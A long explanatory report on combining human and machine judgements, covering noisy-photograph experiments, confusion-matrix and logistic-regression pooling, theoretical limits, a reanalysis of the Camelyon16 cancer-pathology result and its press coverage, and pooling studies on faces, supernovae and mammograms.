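For every 100 images in the bottom row, both judges are wrong on 1 and exactly one judge is wrong on 18. A referee who always sided with the correct judge when the two disagreed would make 1 error. The formula makes 3.5, so it follows the wrong judge on about 2.5 of the 18 disagreements. It does this well because a judge who is wrong usually has weak evidence, which puts the judge's score close to the dividing line.

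This correlation is between the judges' underlying scores, not between their errors as in a joint outcome table. For two judges with 10 per cent error on a two-label task, a score correlation of 0.4 corresponds to an error correlation of a little under 0.2. The table also shows the best that pooling could do, because it assumes the formula has both judges' complete scores, which a person rarely supplies. When the judges differ greatly in accuracy, a higher correlation can even improve the pooled result.

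### The experiment with noisy photographs

To test the model, Steyvers and colleagues took 1,200 ImageNet photographs, divided equally among 16 categories such as chair, knife, truck, elephant and bird. They distorted each photograph at four levels of phase noise, which randomly shifts the wave patterns that make up a picture. People and networks both made many mistakes on the resulting 4,800 images.

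The 145 participants each labelled 200 images and rated their confidence, giving 28,997 classifications in all and at least six per image. The team also ran five networks on the same images: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19, ResNet152 and DenseNet161. It made four versions of each, retrained on noisy pictures for different lengths of time, so that some were worse than the participants and some better. The team used a statistical program to estimate the hidden scores and correlations from images with known labels, then measured the accuracy of each pair on other images.

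People and networks failed on different pictures. On one group of images, including two of bears and two of ovens, at most one of six participants was right, while at least four of the five networks were. On another group, including two cars and two cats, all six participants were right and highly confident, while at most one network was right.

The correlation between scores was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. In the equal-accuracy example above, two people with 10 per cent error each and a correlation of 0.7 would have a combined error of 8.2 per cent. Pairing one of them with an equally accurate network, with a correlation of 0.4, would reduce that to 6.3 per cent.

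A second judge of any kind tends to help, so when a hybrid beats one person, adding a second person might have helped just as much as adding the machine. Steyvers and colleagues therefore require a hybrid to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Many of their hybrids passed this test, especially when the noise was high. AlexNet was so inaccurate that pairing it with a person did not always beat two people.

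The team also removed information from the formula to find out what each part contributed. The class-specific error model in this table corrects for each judge's tendency to mix up certain labels, such as calling bears dogs. The figures are error rates, averaged over the five networks.

| Information used | Lowest noise | Second level | Third level | Highest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5% | 14.2% | 23.1% | 36.4% |
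| Labels and error model | 9.9% | 12.8% | 19.5% | 32.6% |
| Labels and human confidence | 9.7% | 12.4% | 18.5% | 31.4% |
| Labels and machine confidence | 7.5% | 10.5% | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| All of these | 6.7% | 9.4% | 15.0% | 25.2% |

In a sample of the classifications that Kerrigan and colleagues used, people working alone had error rates of 10.0, 14.1 and 23.0 per cent at the three lower noise levels. A pair that pools only its labels is no better than a person at those levels, as expected from the argument about two-way votes. Almost all of the gain comes from the information added to the labels. Machine confidence raised the odds of a right answer by about 29 per cent, and human confidence and the error model raised them by about 11 per cent each. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that machine confidence helped more because a network scores all 16 labels, while a person rates only the one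 chosen. They recommend asking people how sure they are, because it takes little effort and helps about as much as modelling their habitual mistakes.

The team made 320 comparisons, covering four noise levels, four amounts of retraining and 20 pairings of networks. Hybrids passed the strict test only in a fairly narrow band, where the person and the network were about equally accurate. Outside the band, two judges of the more accurate kind did better than one of each. The model predicted a similar band from the measured correlations. The band would be wider if human and machine scores were completely uncorrelated, but even then the hybrid would do worse if the difference in accuracy were large enough.

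These results are good evidence that people and networks of that generation had different weaknesses, and that a formula could exploit the differences. They are weaker evidence about practical work, because the participants were not specialists and the pictures were artificially degraded. The networks also dated from when machines were just catching up with people on ImageNet, and a much better network would fall outside the band.

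### Merging a plain label with a machine's probabilities

Many existing records of human judgements contain only labels, with no confidence ratings. Kerrigan and colleagues present a three-step method for pooling these labels with a network's probabilities.

A *confusion matrix* measures a person's labelling habits by recording how often they give each label when each label is true. Suppose there are three labels, and the person says "dog" for 85 per cent of dogs, 10 per cent of bears and 5 per cent of cats. An answer of "dog" is strong evidence for a dog, weaker evidence for a bear and very weak evidence for a cat.

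The second step is to correct the network's confidence, since modern networks tend to be overconfident. Kerrigan and colleagues use *temperature scaling*, which raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to one. If *T* is greater than 1, the probabilities move closer together, but their order does not change. Suppose the network gives 0.95 to bear, 0.04 to dog and 0.01 to cat. With *T* = 2, these become 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08.

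The third step multiplies each corrected probability by the matching entry in the confusion matrix. Suppose the person has said "dog".

| Label | Network, corrected | Chance that the person says "dog" | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.076 | 36% |
| Dog | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.133 | 62% |
| Cat | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 2% |

The merged answer is dog. With the network's uncorrected probabilities, the same multiplication would have given bear 73 per cent and dog 26. The correction never alters the network's own answer, but it can change the merged one because it determines how strongly the network's probabilities count against the person's answer. In one of the team's real cases, a participant called a bear a dog, while a network gave bear 86 per cent, which the correction lowered to 78. The merged answer was still bear, at 74 per cent.

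This multiplication is the same as adding log-odds, with the person's track record in place of a stated confidence, so it makes the same assumption of independence. To check that assumption, the team measured how much information the person's label gave about the network's label once the true label was known. This measure is zero if the two are completely independent. It was 0.03 to 0.04 on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, compared with 2.4 to 2.8 when the true label was not known. On the noisy ImageNet photographs, it rose from 0.12 at the lowest noise level to between 0.31 and 0.36 at the highest, so the assumption was only roughly true there.

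The method worked anyway. The table shows error rates for eight of the 12 pairings the team tested, each with one human label per image.

| Photographs | Network | Person | Network alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-164 | 4.6% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10H | PreResNet-164 | 4.6% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10H | DenseNet | 4.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
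| ImageNet, lowest noise | VGG-19 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, second level | VGG-19 | 14.1% | 12.6% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet, third level | VGG-19 | 23.0% | 15.5% | 11.6% |
| ImageNet, highest noise | VGG-19 | 39.8% | 22.1% | 19.6% |

The merged answers had a lower error rate than either judge alone in all 12 pairings. In the last row, the person was wrong nearly twice as often as the network, but merging their answers still gave an error rate 2.5 percentage points below the network's. In the first row, the network's error rate was more than twice the person's, and the merged answers still had an error rate almost a percentage point below the person's. The team did not compare these pairs with pairs of networks or pairs of people, so this is an easier test than the strict one.

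Correcting the network's confidence lowered the merged error in 11 of the 12 pairings. The team also tried discarding the network's probabilities and merging only the two judges' labels, using a confusion matrix for each judge. On CIFAR-10H, this did no better than the more accurate judge alone for three of the four networks. It helped on the noisy photographs, but only after training on many labelled images.

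A confusion matrix for 16 labels has 256 entries, but Kerrigan and colleagues needed only ten images with known labels for the pair to beat both its members. Their method starts by assuming that the person is usually right and adjusts that assumption as evidence comes in. A variant needs no known labels because it estimates them along with the two judges' reliability, but it requires more human answers.

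### A simpler rule

The model of Steyvers and colleagues is slow to run and hard to extend beyond two judges. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* replaces it with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. For a choice between two options, the evidence for the first is

β₀ + βH·*x*H + βM·*x*M

where *x*H is the person's confidence, counted as positive for the first option and negative for the second, and *x*M is the same for the machine. The weights β come from past cases and reflect how accurate and well calibrated each judge has been. Suppose the person chooses the first option with a confidence of 60 and a weight of 0.02, and the machine chooses the second with a confidence of 1.5 and a weight of 0.5. With β₀ at zero, the evidence is 1.2 − 0.75 = 0.45, which corresponds to a probability of 61 per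 cent for the first option. Adding another judge means adding another term.

The researchers tested this rule on the Irvine photographs. At the highest noise level, where most of the networks were more accurate than the participants, adding a person improved every team of one or two networks. At the lowest noise level, the rule did better than the original model. It also runs in seconds, orders of magnitude faster than the original.

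When the researchers removed confidence from their rule and kept only the choices, human-machine teams did equally well on the photographs, and pairs of networks did better than they had with confidence included. The researchers attribute this to the networks' scores, which were bunched near the top of the scale and so carried little information. Steyvers and colleagues had found that machine confidence clearly helped on the same photographs, but they used scores for all 16 labels and a model that adjusted for how each network scored. Raw confidence is evidently not always enough, and the formula may have to correct it first.

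Confidence did matter on a second task. Neuroscientists made 503 judgements, each time choosing between the real summary of a study and a version with altered results. Three versions of the language model Llama 2 were slightly more accurate than the experts. Adding an expert still improved every team of models, and one model paired with an expert did better than two models. When confidence was left out, teams with an expert were no longer reliably better. The researchers had deliberately avoided the best available models, because a far more accurate model can leave a person with nothing to add.

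### What no formula can guarantee

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim that once the correlation between two judges' errors exceeds a cut-off, no rule based on answers and confidence can make the pair better than its better member. According to their analysis, the cut-off falls as the number of labels grows. For the 16 labels of the Irvine photographs, they predict a cut-off of 0.19, and they report observing one of 0.20 across 4,000 pairs of people and networks.

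This conflicts with the model of Steyvers and colleagues, in which two equally accurate judges gain at any correlation below 1. The paper by Guo and colleagues is also inconsistent. Its explanation puts the cut-off for two judges with 80 per cent accuracy at 0.8, but its formula gives 3.2, which no correlation can reach. Guo and colleagues note that the formula is exact only for judges who are barely better than chance. A safer conclusion is that the gain shrinks steadily as correlation rises. In the equal-accuracy example, pooling at a correlation of 0.9 cuts the error only from 10 to 9.4 per cent, and small mistakes in estimating the weights could easily cancel that gain.

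When people and a model tend to make the same errors, one response is to try to lower that correlation. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* describes attempts to do this with prompts meant to make a model err on different cases than people do. The prompts had little effect on forecasting tasks, and the paper suggests that developers may have to change how they train a model.

The theorem of Peng and colleagues sets a more basic limit on pooling. Any fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into a yes or no will, in some situations, do worse than the *less* accurate of the two judges, unless it essentially always follows the same judge. An invented example with 125 scans shows how this can happen.

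| Number of scans | Person's probability of disease | Machine's probability of disease | Scans with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 |

A person and a machine read the same 125 scans, and both are perfectly calibrated. The person assigns a 0.9 probability of disease to 100 scans, of which 90 show disease, and 0.4 to the other 25, of which 10 do. The same is true of the machine. Each makes 20 errors alone, from 10 false alarms and 10 missed cases. A rule that follows the more confident judge makes 30, because it still misses 10 cases and raises a false alarm on all 20 scans where the two disagree. Averaging the probabilities or adding the log-odds gives the same result. The person's 0.9 is accurate across all the scans that receive it, but none of the 10 that the machine rates at 0.4 show disease.

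Peng and colleagues make an exception for when a calibrated judge is completely certain, because following that judge is then always safe. This suggests giving one judge the main responsibility and letting the other overrule only obvious mistakes. Near-certainty is not enough, since a probability of 0.95 can be as misleading as 0.9 was here.

Pooling calibrated judges is therefore safe only if they are also independent or someone has data on how their judgments are correlated. Kerrigan and colleagues relied mainly on independence and checked how closely it held. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the correlation from images that both judges had labelled and whose true labels were known. A hospital that wanted to pool its doctors' readings with a program's would need similar records of the doctors' unaided readings. It would also have to repeat the check whenever the program, the doctors or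 the mix of patients changed, because the old weights might not suit the new errors.

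## The 0.5 per cent result in cancer pathology and what it measured

In 2016 a team from Harvard Medical School and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that pooling a pathologist's judgements with a program's cut the pathologist's error rate by about 85 per cent, to roughly 0.5 per cent. Government officials, journalists and companies repeated the figure, which became one of the best-known results for a human-machine pair. However, the figure is not the share of slides that the pair misdiagnosed. Within months, an improved version of the program did almost as well alone as the pair had.

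### The Camelyon16 contest

Breast cancer often spreads first to the lymph nodes in the armpit. Surgeons remove one or more of these nodes, and a pathologist searches thin, stained slices of them for tumour cells. Doctors use the result to help determine the cancer's stage and choose treatment. Deposits more than 2 millimetres across, called macrometastases, are fairly easy to find, but a pathologist can easily miss micrometastases, which measure between 0.2 and 2 millimetres, among millions of normal cells.

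Camelyon16 was a contest for programs that do this search. Its organisers scanned 399 slides from two Dutch hospitals. They gave entrants 270 to train on, of which 110 had metastases, and kept 129 for the test, of which 49 had metastases and 80 did not. For every difficult slide, and every slide that looked healthy, they checked the label with an antibody stain that makes tumour cells stand out, so the labels didn't depend only on what a person could see in the ordinary slide.

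A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so Wang, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer*, split the job into stages. They first removed the blank background, about 82 per cent of an average slide. They then cut millions of patches, each 256 pixels square, from the training slides and trained GoogLeNet, the 2014 ImageNet winner, to label each patch as tumour or normal. It labelled 98.4 per cent of patches correctly, compared with 92.1 per cent for AlexNet. Many of its errors were false alarms on normal tissue that resembles cancer, so the team added more patches of that kind to the training set and retrained it.

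Even 98.4 per cent accuracy is too low to judge a slide patch by patch, because a 1.6 per cent error rate would produce 160 false alarms on a healthy slide with 10,000 patches of tissue. The team therefore arranged the patch scores into a map of the slide and measured 28 features of the map, such as the share of tissue that looked like tumour and the length of the largest suspicious region. A random forest then used these features to estimate the probability that the slide contained cancer.

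This program won the contest in April 2016 with an AUC of 0.925. For comparison, the organisers had one experienced pathologist examine the same test slides with no time limit, and the pathologist's AUC was 0.966. Wang and colleagues then combined the pathologist's judgements with their program's and obtained an AUC of 0.995.

### What the 0.5 per cent counts

Wang and colleagues wrote that the pathologist's AUC of 0.9664 reflected "a 3.4 percent error rate" and that the combination lowered this to 0.52 per cent. Both figures are one minus the AUC, which is the share of pairs of slides, one with cancer and one healthy, that the scores put in the wrong order, counting each tie as half. The test set had 49 × 80 = 3,920 such pairs.

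| Judge | AUC | One minus AUC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.925 | 7.5% | 294 |
| Pathologist | 0.9664 | 3.4% | 132 |
| Both combined | 0.9948 | 0.5% | 20 |

The 0.52 per cent figure cannot be the share of slides misdiagnosed, because there were 129 slides and a single wrong diagnosis would be 0.8 per cent.

About 20 wrongly ordered pairs of slides can mean very different numbers of wrong diagnoses. If one slide with cancer scored below 20 healthy slides and all the others were in order, the best threshold would misclassify only that slide. If the scores of several cancerous and healthy slides were interleaved, even the best threshold could misclassify as many as 6. The error rate of the pathologist and machine together could therefore have been anywhere from 0.8 to 4.7 per cent at the best threshold, and higher at a worse one. Wang and colleagues report neither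 a threshold nor a count of wrong diagnoses.

The organisers reported that the pathologist had a sensitivity of 93.8 per cent and a specificity of 98.7 per cent. This works out at 3 missed cancers and 1 false alarm in 129 slides, an error rate of 3.1 per cent. The published AUCs do not show whether the pair misdiagnosed fewer slides than the pathologist did alone.

It is partly a coincidence that 3.1 per cent is so close to the quoted 3.4. When a judge answers only yes or no, every missed cancer ties with every healthy slide that the judge cleared, and the arithmetic simplifies to

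1 − AUC = (share of cancers missed + share of healthy slides flagged) / 2

For the pathologist this gives (6.1 + 1.25) / 2, or 3.7 per cent. The actual figure is a little lower because the pathologist rated each slide on a five-step scale of confidence. This shortcut does not work for a program that gives every slide its own score, because hardly any of the scores are tied.

By the same counts, the improvement rested on few slides. One false alarm can put at most 49 pairs in the wrong order, so at least 83 of the pathologist's 132 wrongly ordered pairs involved the 3 missed cancers. Most of the reduction came from the combination scoring those three slides higher relative to the healthy ones. That could be a real and useful correction, since these are the slides on which a pathologist most needs help, but three slides are weak evidence for a general claim about people and machines. The organisers'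 95 per cent confidence interval for the pathologist's AUC ran from 0.927 to 0.998, which includes the combined result.

Wang and colleagues also do not explain how they merged the two sets of judgements. They may have averaged them, multiplied the odds or fitted weights. The pathologist had rated only the test slides, so if the team adjusted its formula to suit that pathologist, it had to use the same slides on which it measured the result, which would make the result look better than it should. They attribute the gain to errors that were "not strongly correlated", the condition on which pooling depends, but report neither a correlation nor a joint outcome table.

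The contest's second task, which was to mark each metastasis, gives some independent support for that explanation. The pathologist never marked healthy tissue as tumour but missed 27.6 per cent of the metastases. The program found more metastases than the pathologist did once it was allowed more than two false alarms per slide. So the pathologist tended to overlook small tumours, while the program tended to mark healthy tissue as tumour.

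### How the figure spread

The team itself was the first to restate AUC as accuracy. In *Better Together*, a 2016 press release from Harvard Medical School, Aditya Khosla said that the program was accurate about 92 per cent of the time and the pathologist 96 per cent. Andrew Beck, who led the laboratory, said that combining them gave "99.5 percent accuracy". Beck and Khosla had recently founded PathAI, which develops AI for pathology.

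Other accounts then described the experiment even less accurately. NVIDIA's *Deep Learning System Improves Breast Cancer Detection* (2016) said that "human pathologists" were accurate 96 per cent of the time, but the figure came from one pathologist. Live Science's headline, *AI Boosts Cancer Screens to Nearly 100 Percent Accuracy*, suggested a screening test, although the slides came from patients who already had breast cancer. According to RTInsights' *A Smarter Breast Cancer Diagnosis, Thanks to Deep Learning*, the team had reduced the human error rate in diagnosis by 85 per cent.

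In October 2016 a White House report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, used the figure to illustrate its claim that a human-machine team can be more effective than either alone. It gave error rates of 7.5 per cent for the AI and 3.5 per cent for a human pathologist, and stated that combining them "lowered the error rate to 0.5 percent". The report cited Wang and colleagues, who give 3.4 per cent for the pathologist and no error rate for the program. It also described the work as an example from radiology, the reading of scans such as X-rays, rather than pathology. A few pages earlier, it had qualified the human error rate on ImageNet as being "according to one error measure", but it did not qualify the cancer figures in this way.

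### The contest's final results

Camelyon16 stayed open until November 2016, by which time 23 teams had entered 32 programs. The organisers published the full results the following year. The best program, a second entry from the Harvard and MIT team, reached an AUC of 0.994 with no human help. That is equivalent to putting about 24 of 3,920 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 20 for the earlier combination of program and pathologist.

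The organisers attributed the improvement mainly to a step that corrected for differences in how slides had been stained. The new entry also used two networks and trained them on altered copies of the slides. These ordinary engineering changes improved the program nearly as much as adding a pathologist had in the spring. Nobody reported combining the improved program with the pathologist, and the test set would have been too small to measure much of a gain, because so few pairs were left to correct.

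The original result is still a plausible example of pooling decisions from two judges of fairly similar accuracy. But the argument it offered for keeping a pathologist in the process depended on a program that was out of date by the end of the year.

The pathologist in the comparison also had an unusually long time, spending about 30 hours on the 129 slides, or 14 minutes on each. The organisers separately asked 11 pathologists to go through the same slides in about two hours, a pace meant to resemble routine work. Their average AUC was 0.810, and the best reached 0.884. They rarely raised a false alarm, with an average specificity of 98.5 per cent, but they found only 62.8 per cent of the slides with cancer. They found 38.3 per cent of the slides whose largest tumour was a micrometastasis.

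These figures imply that a typical member of the panel missed about 18 cancers and raised one false alarm, an error rate of about 15 per cent. One minus the average AUC again gives a different figure, 19 per cent. Such a pathologist and the improved program would differ greatly in accuracy, and hybrid pairs with that kind of gap lost their advantage in the noisy-photograph experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

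However, the panel's results probably understate how well pathologists do in practice. Each pathologist saw only one slide per patient and could not order the antibody stain, which Dutch hospitals must use when the ordinary slide looks healthy. The organisers also included far more micrometastases than a hospital normally sees. The physician Eric Topol, quoted in Axios' *AI advances at detecting cancer*, called the work the most impressive so far but said it was "not a real world validation".

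### Advice on the same task

If pathologists mostly miss small tumours and seldom raise false alarms, a program could help by showing them where to look. Researchers at Google tested this with LYNA (Lymph Node Assistant), which they had trained on the Camelyon16 slides. In *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes* (2018), Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues had six pathologists read 70 new slides both with and without LYNA's advice. They did not pool the program's judgements with the pathologists' own.

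LYNA outlined suspicious regions in one colour for high confidence and another for moderate confidence. The team limited the number of moderate-confidence outlines on each slide to avoid distracting the pathologists. Each pathologist read every slide twice, at least four weeks apart. Half started with assistance and half without, and each then alternated between the two from one block of slides to the next. Readers got faster in the second session whether or not they had help, which is why this design matters.

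The pathologists detected 91.2 per cent of micrometastases with assistance and 83.3 per cent without it. These percentages can be converted to numbers of wrong readings. The table leaves out eight slides that had only isolated tumour cells, which the team did not score.

| Type of slide | Readings in each condition | Wrong without LYNA | Wrong with LYNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (24 slides) | 144 | 1 | 0 |
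| Micrometastasis (19 slides) | 114 | 19 | 10 |
| Macrometastasis (19 slides) | 114 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 372 | 24 | 16 |

Assistance lowered the error rate from 6.5 to 4.3 per cent. These figures measure wrong diagnoses, unlike the 0.5 per cent from Camelyon16.

The pair also appears to have outperformed the program alone. A program's errors depend on its threshold, so the fair comparison is with its performance at every possible threshold. On the slides with micrometastases and the healthy slides, all six assisted pathologists did better than LYNA could at any threshold. This result meets the definition of complementarity, although it rests on only 43 slides and Steiner and colleagues did not report a statistical test of the difference.

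The pathologists contributed by rejecting LYNA's errors. LYNA outlined harmless tissue on 8 of the 24 healthy slides, once with high confidence, when it misclassified dead fatty tissue as tumour. All six pathologists dismissed every one of these outlines, so a person corrected the machine in 48 readings.

The pathologists were less successful when LYNA correctly flagged something that looked harmless. All the macrometastasis errors in the table came from one slide with poor contrast, on which LYNA had outlined the tumour with moderate confidence. Four of the six pathologists missed it without the outline, and all six missed it with the outline. Another slide accounted for 6 of the 10 micrometastasis errors with assistance. Its tumour cells were scattered, and although LYNA highlighted some of them, no pathologist classified the slide as a micrometastasis with or without assistance.

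The study could not test the most worrying situation, in which a program misses a tumour and the pathologist trusts it, because LYNA outlined at least one region on every slide that contained cancer. Steiner and colleagues acknowledged this gap and called for larger studies. They all worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and owned its shares.

Press coverage of LYNA made the same substitution as in 2016. Fortune (2018) reported that the program could tell slides with and without cancer apart "99% of the time", which matches its AUC of 99.0 per cent on the slides used by Steiner and colleagues.

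### Studies from 2024 to 2026

More recent studies have mostly tested advice too, and nearly all have found that it saves time. In *Artificial Intelligence Helps Pathologists* (2024), assistance cut the average reading time from 129 to 58 seconds per slide. For two of the three pathologists, sensitivity in finding metastases also rose from 74.5 to 93.5 per cent.

The gain in accuracy was smaller when a hospital used such a program on current patients. In the CONFIDENT-B trial, described in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, pathologists had an overall sensitivity of 60 per cent with AI and 55.8 per cent without. For micrometastases alone, the gain was 30 percentage points. The trial did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have had different proportions of large and small tumours, which would explain why the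 overall gain was smaller. Timed readings took 3 minutes 41 seconds with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without, and the pathologists needed antibody stains for fewer patients.

Two studies from 2026 also look at efficiency. *AI for pathologists* tested a commercial program on 172 slides and, according to its title, found that the program improved efficiency while preserving accuracy. The researchers had excluded slides with equivocal diagnoses, where a second opinion might be most useful. In *Deep learning-assisted detection of lymph node metastases in bladder cancer*, Gorczynski, Tarján and Neittaanmäki (2026) extended the approach to another cancer and measured pathologists' efficiency.

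The most informative recent figures on accuracy come from *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* (Kalykakis, Tarampoulous and colleagues, September 2026). LYDIA is a commercial program that marks possible tumours in lymph nodes from several types of cancer, and some of the researchers worked for its maker. Four pathologists each read 105 slides, first without the program and then with it. Their sensitivity rose from 77.3 to 87.3 per cent and their specificity from 89.2 to 92.5 per cent. Errors fell from 81 to 47 out of 420 readings, or from 19.3 to 11.2 per cent. The largest improvement was on isolated tumour cells, the smallest deposits, where sensitivity rose from 40 to 70 per cent.

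Practice could account for some of the improvement, because everyone read the slides unaided first. Kalykakis and colleagues shuffled the slides between sessions during the four-week study, but unlike Steiner and colleagues, they did not have half of the pathologists do the aided reading first.

LYDIA's results support augmentation but not complementarity. With assistance, the pathologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 89.9 per cent. LYDIA alone scored between 91.5 and 93.8 per cent, depending on the type of cancer, when its threshold was set to find 99 per cent of tumours. The comparison is rough because the program was scored on all 351 slides, while the pathologists read a selection of 105 that may have been harder. But these figures provide no evidence that the assisted pathologists made fewer errors than the program would have made alone.

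## Pooling tested on faces, mammograms, skin lesions and telescope images

Camelyon16 compared one program with one pathologist on 129 slides, which is too little to show whether pooling works in general. Other teams have pooled human and machine judgements of faces, mammograms, skin lesions and telescope images, in studies ranging from 20 pairs of photographs to more than 160,000 mammograms. The person and the machine were about equally accurate in some of these studies, and in others one was much more accurate. These studies test whether the narrow band that Steyvers and colleagues found with noisy photographs also appears in practical work.

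### When the two are about equally accurate

Astronomers find exploding stars by photographing the same patch of sky repeatedly and subtracting an older picture from each new one. Whatever remains is either a new object or an artefact of the camera or the subtraction. Wright, Lintott and colleagues (2017), in *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications*, pooled a neural network's judgements of pictures from the Pan-STARRS1 telescope with those of volunteers on a website called Supernova Hunters.

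Volunteers saw the new picture, the old one and the difference between them side by side, and decided whether the marked object was real. At least seven volunteers judged each picture, and the human score was the share who called the object real. The network also gave each object a score between 0 and 1, and the team averaged the two scores. If 6 of 8 volunteers called an object real and the network scored it at 0.55, the combined score was (0.75 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.65. The team accepted every object with a combined score above a chosen threshold.

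The team first tried this on 3,384 objects, then tested it on 10,908 later ones, using its own experts' judgments as reference labels. The figures are the shares of real objects missed.

| False alarms allowed | Volunteers | Network | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.9% | 90.1% | 58.7% |
| 5% | 56.3% | 69.7% | 35.8% |
| 10% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 23.8% |

In the bottom row, the volunteers and the network performed almost equally well, and averaging their scores roughly halved the misses. The two sets of scores were only weakly related (rank correlation 0.12). The network often misjudged bright objects because most of its training pictures showed faint ones, while the volunteers did best on bright objects. The network gave one supernova, SN 2016fev, a score of only 0.39, below the usual cut-off of 0.436 for showing an object to volunteers. The team found the supernova because they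 had lowered the cut-off for a week, and every volunteer who saw it called it real.

Wright and colleagues also reduced the volunteers' misses without the network, by giving more weight to volunteers with a good record on pictures of known type. Misses in the bottom row fell from 45.6 per cent with a simple vote to 31.2 per cent, about two-thirds of the improvement the network had brought. Averaging the weighted votes with the network's score lowered the misses further, to 20.5 per cent.

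Nearly all these objects had already passed the network's own cut-off, which removed the artefacts it could recognise most easily and made it look weaker than it was. On an earlier, unfiltered test set, the network missed about 21 per cent of real objects at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Here it missed 90.1 per cent at the same false alarm rate, although the new pictures were probably harder too. The volunteers therefore matched the network only on objects that had passed its cut-off.

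Forensic examiners who compare photographs of faces also came close to the best program of their time. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested these examiners, other groups of people and four networks built between 2015 and 2017. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Study Validates Face Recognition Experts*, participants rated 20 pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale for how likely each pair was to show the same person. The team had chosen very difficult pairs. The newest network scored above the median examiner.

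Phillips and colleagues pooled judgements by averaging ratings. Several examiners together were substantially more accurate than one alone, but one examiner with the best network was more accurate than two examiners. This meets half of the strict test that Steyvers and colleagues set, which also requires the hybrid to beat two machines. The comparison with two examiners is also the more useful one for a laboratory that already has a second examiner check each case. However, the test used 20 pairs of faces, so each pair counts for 5 percentage points of an error rate, and testing more people on the same pairs does not show how well the result would carry over to other faces.

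O'Toole, Abdi and colleagues (2007) reported a much larger gain in an earlier experiment, described in *Fusing Face-Verification Algorithms and Humans*. They combined people's ratings with similarity scores from seven algorithms to match faces photographed in different lighting. They treated the people's ratings as scores from an eighth algorithm and used partial least squares regression, which finds a weight for each set of scores so that the weighted sum best predicts whether two pictures show the same person.

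*Face Recognition by Humans and Machines* (O'Toole, 2011), a later chapter, reports that the best algorithm alone had an error rate of 12 per cent. Combining all seven algorithms lowered the rate to 6 per cent, and adding people lowered it to 0.3 per cent. In the original comparison, three of the seven algorithms had been more accurate than people.

This final drop is bigger than the theory of pooling predicts. If the people's combined ratings were as accurate as the best algorithm, with 12 per cent error, and uncorrelated with the scores of the seven algorithms, the formula of Steyvers and colleagues would give a pooled error of about 2.6 per cent, nearly nine times the reported figure. The drop may have been bigger because the ratings of many people together were far more accurate than one person's, or because people and algorithms tended to fail on opposite kinds of face pair. The fitted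 weights may also have suited these faces unusually well.

Pairing one person with one algorithm is closer to how an institution might use pooling. In *Fusing Individual Algorithms and Humans Improves Face Recognition Accuracy* (2006), O'Toole, Jiang and colleagues found that such pairs made 47 per cent fewer errors on average than the algorithm alone. The best weights varied widely from pair to pair, and they concluded that no single weighting would suit everyone.

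One reason may be how people express confidence. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared forensic examiners with "super-recognisers", people naturally very good with faces. The two groups were similarly accurate, but super-recognisers decided quickly, reported high confidence and leaned towards answering "same person", while examiners worked slowly and reported more moderate confidence. Averaging the raw ratings would give super-recognisers more influence than examiners, even though they are no more reliable.

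### When one is clearly better

In the largest of these studies, radiologists performed much better than the machines. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest for programs that estimate from a mammogram whether a woman will be diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months. The contest attracted 126 teams from 44 countries. The organisers kept the images behind a firewall, so teams had to submit their programs to be trained and tested.

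The contest's main data came from a health provider in the US state of Washington. The organisers reserved the records of 25,657 women, 283 of whom had cancer, for the final test. They then repeated the test on 68,008 women from the Stockholm region, 780 of whom had cancer. The human judgements were radiologists' decisions in routine screening to recall a woman for further examination or to clear her.

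To compare a program's score with a yes-or-no decision, the organisers set the program's threshold so that it found the same share of cancers as the radiologists, then compared false alarms. The American radiologists found 85.9 per cent of cancers and recalled 9.5 per cent of healthy women. At the same sensitivity, the best program would have recalled 33.7 per cent of healthy women, and a combination of the eight best programs would have recalled 23.9 per cent.

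The organisers used logistic regression to combine the eight programs' scores with the radiologist's decision, coded as 1 for a recall and 0 otherwise. The false alarm rate fell from 9.5 to 8.0 per cent with no loss of sensitivity, which means 15 fewer unnecessary recalls for every 1,000 healthy women. Schaffter and colleagues estimated that a similar improvement across the United States would spare more than half a million women a year an unnecessary follow-up.

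Programs that raise two and a half times as many false alarms as a radiologist can still help, because their scores rank women who received the same decision from the radiologist. The merged rule can clear the recalled women with the lowest scores. A few of them will have cancer, but the rule can make up for these missed cancers by recalling women with very high scores whom the radiologist had cleared. False alarms fall overall if the scores contain information that the radiologist's decision leaves out. Some of that information may have been available without a program, since radiologists are surely more worried about some of the women they recall than about others, but the records contain only a yes or no.

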